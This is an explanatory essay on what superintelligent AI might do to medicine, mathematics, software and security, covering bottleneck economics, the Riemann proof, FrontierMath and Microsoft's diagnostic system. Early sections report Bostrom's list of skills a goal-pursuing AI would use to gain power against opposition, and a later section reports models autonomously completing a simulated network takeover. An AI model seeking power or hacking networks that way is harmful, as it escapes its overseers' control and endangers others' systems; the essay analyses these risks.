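# What superintelligent systems would probably do to medicine, defence, education and the distribution of power

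## What a superintelligent system would be, and what limits its effects

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far outperforms the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good described a similar idea in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced most of the terms now used to discuss it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). For years afterwards, the people who discussed it were mostly philosophers and a fairly small group of AI researchers. By late 2026, the heads of large technology companies were talking about it in public, and some spoke as if it already existed.

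Nobody can measure how a superintelligent system would affect medicine, defence, education or the distribution of power, because no undisputed example exists. Predictions have to rely on tests of existing systems and the history of older technologies, and it is uncertain whether such a system will be built. Much of the reasoning is about what a task requires besides intelligence, and how long those other parts take.

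### Three forms, and a narrower kind of superiority

In 2014, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The definition leaves open how it would be built and whether it would be conscious. He distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing team or institution. A quality superintelligence is fast and also thinks better than humans, roughly as humans think better than other animals, so it could solve problems that no group of humans could solve, however fast they worked.

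Software is easy to copy, so the forms are easy to combine. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that combines all of them, which he prefers to call "powerful AI". He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies that can cooperate or work on separate tasks. It has no body, but it has everything a person working from a computer has, including internet access and the means to give people instructions, and it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through that computer.

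A later definition, given by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also requires machine superintelligence to be capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances, across many sectors and much faster than people are used to. They assume its arrival as a starting point and do not argue that it is likely. It is better here to leave the effect out of the definition. A machine that could outthink every doctor alive might still have to wait five years for the result of a drug trial, and people disagree about whether it would.

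A system can also be superhuman in one domain, meaning that it outperforms the best human experts at one kind of task but not necessarily at others. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, but their skill at chess is not evidence of skill in medicine. General-purpose models are harder to classify. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026), drawing on that year's International AI Safety Report, describes models that solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. It also notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence.

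Some sceptics think a superintelligent system is impossible. A columnist for ITWeb, a technology news site, objects that the word "superintelligence" treats speed, recall, reasoning and judgement as a single property that engineers can simply increase. The objection is fair against phrases like "a thousand times smarter", which have no clear meaning. It is weaker against a definition that compares machines with experts, since one can make that comparison field by field without a common scale of intelligence. Such a definition is still vague about how many fields count as "nearly all" and how large a margin counts as "far".

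### The claim of November 2026

That vagueness mattered on 22 November 2026, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a long statement that began "Superintelligence is arriving." He was responding to an announcement the day before by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, who said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

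Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, sets out Wang's argument that AI models could not do the daily work of engineers and business people because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical competence, not intellect. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 began solving the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Wang reasoned that those problems already demand more raw intellect than engineers and business people need in their daily work. In Wang's account, two years of work on the missing knowledge, context and competence produced the advances in coding, computer security and autonomous work. Wang concluded that the gaps still left in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

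Elon Musk went further, writing the same day that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, collected replies to Wang's post. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger came from the people who own the technology. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang but pointed out that he had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so.

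The evidence for the claim was thin at the time. Raj reported that mathematicians were still scrutinising the proof, and Common Dreams called it unverified. Outlook India said the hypothesis remained unsolved and described only an improvement to a related bound. If the proof holds, it would show that a mathematician working with an AI system can do something no mathematician had managed alone, which is evidence of superhuman ability in one domain. Extending that conclusion to every field requires Wang's further premise that intellect was what had been scarce, and that the remaining gaps, including experimentation, are small and routine. Experimentation is an odd thing to count as a small gap, because it takes up most of the timetable in medicine.

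### Strategic skills and returns to intelligence

There are two well-known ways to guess what a superintelligent system would do first. Bostrom's, from his 2014 book, starts from power and lists the six skills that would matter most to a system pursuing a large goal against opposition: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that excels at one of these can use it to gain the others. A skilled hacker can get access to computers, an economically productive system can earn the money to rent them, and a system that is good at AI research (which developers increasingly hand to their models) can acquire whatever skill it lacks.

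The list helps identify which abilities deserve watching, but it gives no speeds, and some of the abilities may have low limits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt two of them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they repeat a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argue that chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, whereas a good team forecasting elections with simple tools may already extract nearly everything the available data contain. If they are right, a superintelligent system would have a smaller advantage in strategy and persuasion than in hacking.

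Amodei starts instead from the economics of production. Economists ask how much an extra unit of labour or capital adds when everything else stays the same, and the answer depends on what is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes asking the same question about intelligence. The returns to intelligence in a field are how much more gets done when more intelligence is applied and nothing else changes. Where these returns are low, the bottleneck is a step that more intelligence does not speed up and that limits the speed of the whole process.

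Amodei names five such limits. First, the outside world moves at its own speed. Cells divide and animals age at a fixed rate, and experiments often have to be done in sequence because each depends on the last. Second, data may be missing. In particle physics, even ingenious theorists have too few measurements to choose among their many theories. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an extremely capable machine could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Fourth, human rules and habits hold back technologies that work, and his examples range from nuclear power to elevators. Fifth, physical laws can't be broken.

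He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add little. He also distinguishes the short run from the long run, because limits that are strict at first may loosen later as intelligence is used to find ways around them, such as laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. His forecast for biology depends on limits loosening in this way.

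MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar ordering, although they expect much faster change overall. They think that mathematics, computer science and computational biology would accelerate most, because those fields advance through reasoning and simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics would accelerate less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

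### Four questions to ask of any field

Amodei's limits are general, and it helps to turn them into questions that one can put to a particular job.

A system's effects depend partly on how easily its answers can be checked. With quick, reliable checks, it can make a million attempts and keep the good one. Software tests and formal proof checkers return results in seconds, but a new teaching method takes a school year to test, and the results are noisy. Missing data and intrinsic complexity matter in practice because they make it hard to tell a right answer from a plausible one.

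A faster mind does digital work faster, but physical processes limit the speed of at least part of any work that involves patients, concrete or missiles.

Trial and error works well when a failed trial costs a few cents of computing time, but where a failure could kill someone, people will insist on slower methods. They will keep doing so for some time after the system has become reliable, because they will need evidence that it is.

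The need for official permission can delay a superintelligent system's effects, sometimes for mundane reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the agency has to publish notice of such meetings 15 days ahead. Committees would quickly fall behind if technology advanced ten times faster, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to technology moving at its usual speed while people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

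These limits can hold back good uses more than harmful ones. An intruder who uses a model to break into a company's network does digital work, learns at once whether an attempt succeeded, loses little when it fails and asks nobody for permission. A hospital that hopes to use the same model for diagnosis differs on at least two of these points, because a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm and the hospital needs approval to use the model.

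### What a bottleneck does to the total

A short formula shows how much a slow step matters. Let *s* be the share of a project's time that AI can accelerate, and *k* the factor by which that share becomes faster. The accelerated part now takes *s*/*k* of the old total, the rest still takes 1 − *s*, and so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967. If a ten-month project consists of eight months of analysis and design and two months of waiting for test results, then *s* = 0.8. If AI does the analysis and design ten times faster, those eight months shrink to 0.8, but the two months of waiting remain. The project then takes 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even with an unlimited *k*, it would still take two months, a speed-up of 5.

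| Share accelerated (*s*) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Past a certain point, making the system faster adds little to the total speedup. In the row for 0.8, going from a system that works ten times faster to one that works a hundred times faster raises the total from 3.6 to 4.8, and further improvement can add at most another 0.2. Raising *s* from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the ceiling from 5 to 20, so the interesting disagreements are about *s*. When Amodei says that intelligence will find ways around its limits, he is in effect predicting that *s* will grow.

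The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow steps don't change. But a more intelligent experimenter might need only three experiments where another needed thirty, which would reduce the total wait even though each experiment took just as long.

### Weak links in an economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the same argument about whole economies and calls it "weak links". The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 a rubber seal failed in the cold and destroyed the shuttle, though its other parts worked. In such a process, the worst component determines the result. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that people have 100 million times more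 transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. They ask what happens to national output if machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks while all other tasks stay as they are. Their answer is that output grows by the factor

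(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where *s* is now the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for. The Greek letter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1 and the expression becomes 1/(1 − *s*), which is the bottleneck formula with an unlimited *k*.

The estimated gains in output are surprisingly small. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% at σ = 1/2. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI taking over all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, they get a one-off gain of roughly 18%. The Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's journal article that uses a larger share for cognitive work and gives a gain of 19%.

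These figures depend heavily on σ. For the same third of the economy, the gain is 50% at σ = 1/2, more than 200% at σ = 3/4, and infinite at σ = 1. The model also holds the remaining tasks fixed, an assumption that believers in superintelligence dispute.

Jones and Tonetti also run a version in which automation spreads over time and speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. These are simulations from a paper still marked preliminary, and their historical basis is also weak. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks each industry had automated by querying ChatGPT,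 a step they themselves call heroic. When they halve that estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Bostrom and colleagues think that growth rates could plausibly rise by several orders of magnitude. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' view that weak links seriously constrain growth. The groups differ on whether machines will remain unable to do some tasks for decades, and no existing data settle that question.

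Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits, which need nearly every link to improve, but may speed up the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one. The growth figures don't show this effect. A model that is superhuman only at software engineering could already help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### How long adoption takes

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think that getting people and institutions to use AI is the slow part. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything and which they still count as normal. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive through the same long series of steps as those of earlier general-purpose technologies. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says the transformative effects will come "over decades."

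The chain Narayanan and Kapoor describe has four stages, each with its own speed limit. Developers produce a more capable model. Someone turns the capability into a product that works reliably in a given trade. Users learn what it is good for and change how they work. Finally, organisations and laws adapt, which often takes collective action. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Better models shorten the first stage but do little to speed up the fourth, so Narayanan and Kapoor say that people should not become more convinced of their view when a new model disappoints, or less convinced when one is brilliant. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, because the obstacles lie outside the system and redesigning it does not remove them.

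AI could speed up its own adoption. Much of what slows a new technology is intellectual work, such as connecting it to old software, retraining staff or writing the safety case for a regulator, and a superintelligent system would be good at all of it. The system Amodei describes would also require fewer changes to the workplace than electricity did. Factories had to be rearranged around electric motors, whereas a system that uses a keyboard, a screen and email as a remote employee does can fit into an existing organisation. He suggests that AI might also help to improve the clinical trial system, or make human trials cheaper and less necessary. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, asks how anyone could be confident, for most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists, that there is no way to speed them up or get around them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*,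 a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that a gradual start makes AI a normal technology.

An episode that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report can support either side. Nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly any ChatGPT users were using them. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that picks the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The capability went largely unused, as the normal-technology view would predict, until one product change removed the obstacle. But that obstacle was easy to remove because it was inside one company's software and nobody else had to agree to the change.

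The reply is strongest, then, for the middle stages, where the remaining work is mostly digital and a firm can decide for itself. It is weaker where the delay comes from waiting for other people's consent. An AI system can draft a hospital's application overnight, but it cannot make the regulator trust it. If the regulator let an AI system do the reviewing as well, it would give up the independent check that the application was meant to provide. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep some of these limits. They write that many of the limits on AI systems are, and should be, external to those systems, so their forecast of decades is partly a recommendation.

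## The tasks machines mastered first: mathematics, software and hacking

Mathematics comes closer than any other intellectual work to meeting all four criteria. No physical process slows it down, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, nobody needs permission to try to prove a theorem, and a machine can often check the result. If the criteria are sound, AI systems should have caught up with the experts early in mathematics, and they roughly did between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

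### Exam questions with known answers

The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test made up of original problems by expert mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, and a single problem can take an expert weeks, according to the institute's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may use up to a million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, to reason and run programs. It then submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Marking only the answer is quick, but it gives a model that reaches the right number by a shrewd guess the same credit as one that could prove it.

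Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best score in July 2025 at 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini. That would be three of the 48 problems Epoch then kept private. Most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 right answers out of 41. OpenAI rounds this to 98% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and calls the test saturated.

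The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty, and even a perfect solver might have lost marks on them. But the faults can't explain the rise, because Epoch saw no need to change the other 31 problems, and in July 2025 the best model solved about three problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, including 28 of the 48 in the old Tier 4. This raises the suspicion that its models learned the answers, in which case they should do better on the problems OpenAI has seen. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared Tier 4 problems and 55% of the withheld ones. With so few problems the difference isn't statistically significant, and it concerns an earlier model than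 Astra, but it counts somewhat against the suspicion.

### Problems nobody had solved

Unlike an exam question, a research problem has no known answer, and it can be hard even to establish that nobody has solved it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of Erdős problems, had not known about.

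Within a year, models were solving problems that really were open, but outsiders could not tell how often they failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI admitted to unsuccessful attempts at other major problems but did not disclose how many, what they cost or how much human guidance the model had. Ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest a far more reliable model than ten in a thousand.

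*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures what share of a fixed set of open problems a model can solve. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model has to prove or disprove each conjecture on its own, with one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

The same model had missed only one question on Tier 4. The Erdős set is deliberately hard, and $300 is a small budget for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, so the 3% applies only to cheap, unassisted attempts. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Larger budgets, newer models and human help could each explain part of the increase, but the count does not separate their effects.

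On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them and reports that mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". The results include the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In late November, mathematicians still had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to go through, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

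The same caution applies to OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. People have not yet verified it with the same confidence as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report.

### What the machines checked in the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released that proof in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician can write out a theorem and every step of its proof unambiguously. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The test is the same whoever wrote the proof. A language model that often makes mistakes can therefore produce a trustworthy proof, because the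 kernel rejects the faulty versions.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of this code on 20 November 2026. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. This was a day before Alexandr Wang's post about superintelligence, so the reports that still called the proof unverified were out of date.

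A proof can have no faulty steps and still prove something weaker than the famous conjecture, if the statement is worded slightly differently. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib and found that they matched, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The kernel that checks the proof might also have a bug. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities ran the proof through several other checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect result. They worked on an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

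Individual mathematicians repeated the work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks. On 22 November a few of the additional ones were still running and the completed ones had found no error, according to a Russian report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors either, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* adds that the proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider classes of function.

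The theorem is about as certain as a new theorem can be, yet nobody fully understands why it is true. Alpöge admits he does not follow all the arguments in his own proof. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it in that state. Conrad is the former doctoral adviser of a mathematician who had spent nearly 12 years on a rival proof without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president says the rules date from before AI, and the institute has not decided what to do.

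The proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. An earlier attempt by Claude, which Anthropic described in August, failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a smaller result. The successful attempt took about six weeks of joint work. Alpöge says he steered the search towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude evidently did mathematics that he could not, but there is no way to know whether it would have gone in that direction without him.

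### Software: far more code, slightly more software

Programs can test other programs, which gives software something like a proof checker, though one that lets more errors through. Programmers write automatic tests that run a piece of code and check that it does what it should. Large projects have thousands of these tests.

The port of Bun shows what AI systems can do under those conditions. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025, and in 2026 Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a human team could write.

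It is also about the easiest large job to check. The old program defines what the new one should do, so nobody had to find out what users wanted. Bun's tests can run against either version because they are mostly written in JavaScript and its close relative TypeScript. Behaviour the tests don't cover remains uncertain, since a test suite, unlike Lean's kernel, gives no guarantee about it.

In ordinary software work, AI tools increase the amount of code written more than the amount of software people use. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that the tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised releases, the versions developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

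If coding goes 2.8 times as fast and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, the bottleneck formula gives a value of about 0.36 for *s*, the share of the work that AI accelerated. The other 64% would be the rest of the work on a release, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and making the parts fit together. On those figures, even infinitely fast coding would raise the rate of releases by only 56%.

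This is a rough calculation. The 180% is the top of a range, and if the typical gain in coding were 100%, *s* would be 0.46 and the ceiling 86%. Coding activity also doesn't measure time saved, and developers may be putting more into each release. Still, the weak links in Jones's growth models are assumptions about whole economies, whereas here coding and the finished product were measured separately, and the gap between them is large.

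Mathematics also seems to be developing a backlog. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays the trader Alexander Gerko's worry that there are already too few mathematicians to process the results AI produces. A proof checker removes the work of finding errors, but someone still has to decide which of several hundred new theorems matter and what to do with them.

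### Hacking, and who got the hacker first

Hackers also get quick feedback. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it, in two of ten attempts. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better.

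Succeeding three times out of ten is harder than it may sound because the steps depend on one another. If all 32 were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of individual steps to finish 30% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, so this calculation only illustrates how small error rates compound over long tasks.

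The test also favoured the attacker, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The results are evidence that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network without help. They don't show that it outperforms the best human hackers, so the case for calling AI "superhuman in one domain" is weaker for hacking than for mathematics. A model that is only as good as a competent expert could still change a great deal, because its owner can run thousands of copies.

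Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair faults in widely used software before attackers had anything comparable. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic extended access to about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software.

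Some critics suspected that the claims about Mythos Preview were marketing. The security company AISLE reported that small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) could spot several of the same faults when given the relevant code. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, although locating the relevant code among millions of lines is a large part of finding a fault. Other critics accepted that the model was dangerous but objected that a private company had decided who would get protection first and had heavily favoured large American firms. Glasswing is an early example of exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. In this case, they were supposed to use that access for everyone's benefit.

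The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders can repair faults. A model can find a fault overnight, but somebody has to write a patch, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, and a regional water company may take months to do so. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview on the institute's test, so the defenders had less time than one might expect from the careful release.

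### What cheap checking fails to predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, drew a general rule from the Riemann proof. In a post reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Mathematics, software and hacking all fit that description. Training is part of the reason. Developers can set a model a checkable task millions of times and strengthen whatever led to the successes, so a quick check helps both to build the skill and to filter the answers later.

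The rule predicts where AI will advance much better than when. Lean has existed since the early 2010s, and mathematics met all four criteria throughout the years when language models were bad at it. Even specialists who knew this got the date badly wrong. Five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved around 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI.

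The criteria also don't measure how hard a problem is. Tier 4 and the Erdős set score the same on all four, but Astra got 97.6% on one and 3% on the other. Nor do the criteria account for access to tools. A hacker doesn't need permission to attack, but the company that owns the best hacking tool can withhold it, as Anthropic did for a while. Models are already good at persuasion, even though it fits the criteria poorly because a speaker rarely learns for certain whether a listener has changed their mind.

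The hardest thing to predict is whether skill at testable tasks carries over to other tasks. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models might solve the deepest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky worries that improving AI is one of the testable tasks, in which case the limits of today's models would be a poor guide to the limits of their successors. The results in this section, including the FrontierMath scores and the Riemann proof, can't show which view is right, because they all come from tasks with a reliable check.

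## Medical diagnosis: Microsoft's MAI-DxO and studies with real patients

Diagnoses are harder to check than mathematical proofs, which a computer program can verify. A doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy to show whether a first guess was right, and sometimes never finds out. Researchers therefore test diagnostic systems on old cases with known answers. Microsoft tested its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, this way and published the results in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, called the results a step towards medical superintelligence, according to Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026).

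### How sequential diagnosis works

Most earlier tests gave a model the whole case at once and asked for the answer, so they didn't test how well it decides what to find out next, which is much of a doctor's job. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive, into dialogues.

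A case opens with two or three sentences about the patient and the complaint. The player, either a doctor or an AI system, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. It rejects vague requests, so the player has to order a particular blood count rather than "blood work".

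Players often order tests that the original doctors never ran. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

Questions and physical examinations count as a visit costing $300, and each test is priced from a large American health system's 2023 list. Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the published diagnosis.

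MAI-DxO is a procedure that makes an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, spending $795 in total.

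### The model's share and Microsoft's share

In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 cases that Microsoft added from emergency department records, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that doctors working without reference materials scored 22% on the journal cases, and the "4 times" in its headline is based on that figure.

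Reference materials alone raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so the machine's lead depends a good deal on what the doctors are allowed to use. In the 2025 version, Microsoft barred its 21 doctors from using search engines because the original cases are online. The doctors averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%.

Most of the system's lead over the doctors came from the underlying model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases. That was about 43 points above the doctors' score, and Microsoft's panel added about four more. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives figures for two other models in which the model and the panel contributed different shares of the lead.

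| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Share of the lead over doctors that the model had alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% | about 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 31% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that the panel helps most when the model is weak. GPT-5.5 is an odd case because it is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower without the panel. Microsoft gave the models only a short, plain prompt when they were tested alone, so part of the panel's benefit may come from clearer instructions, which a hospital could write for itself.

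GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without the panel. A Microsoft spokesperson said that gains shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. The maximum here may be below 100%. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them, or 18%. If the unreviewed cases contain errors at a similar rate, the 85% score may reflect errors in the reference diagnoses more than the model's ability.

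On the journal cases, GPT-5 alone ordered about $8,400 of tests per case, and MAI-DxO cut this by about $3,000. The benchmark's sum is the price of the tests, although Punto Informatico describes it as the cost of running the AI. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost at about 15 cents a case.

### Is it medical superintelligence?

Microsoft uses "medical superintelligence" to mean a system that can outperform the best human experts and health systems, according to DonanımHaber's *Microsoft*. The *Science* study instead compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone, although specialists or whole teams usually handle cases like these. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, so the generalists' score of 36% measures their performance on cases they would normally refer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask whether MAI-DxO should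 be compared with a single physician or a hospital team.

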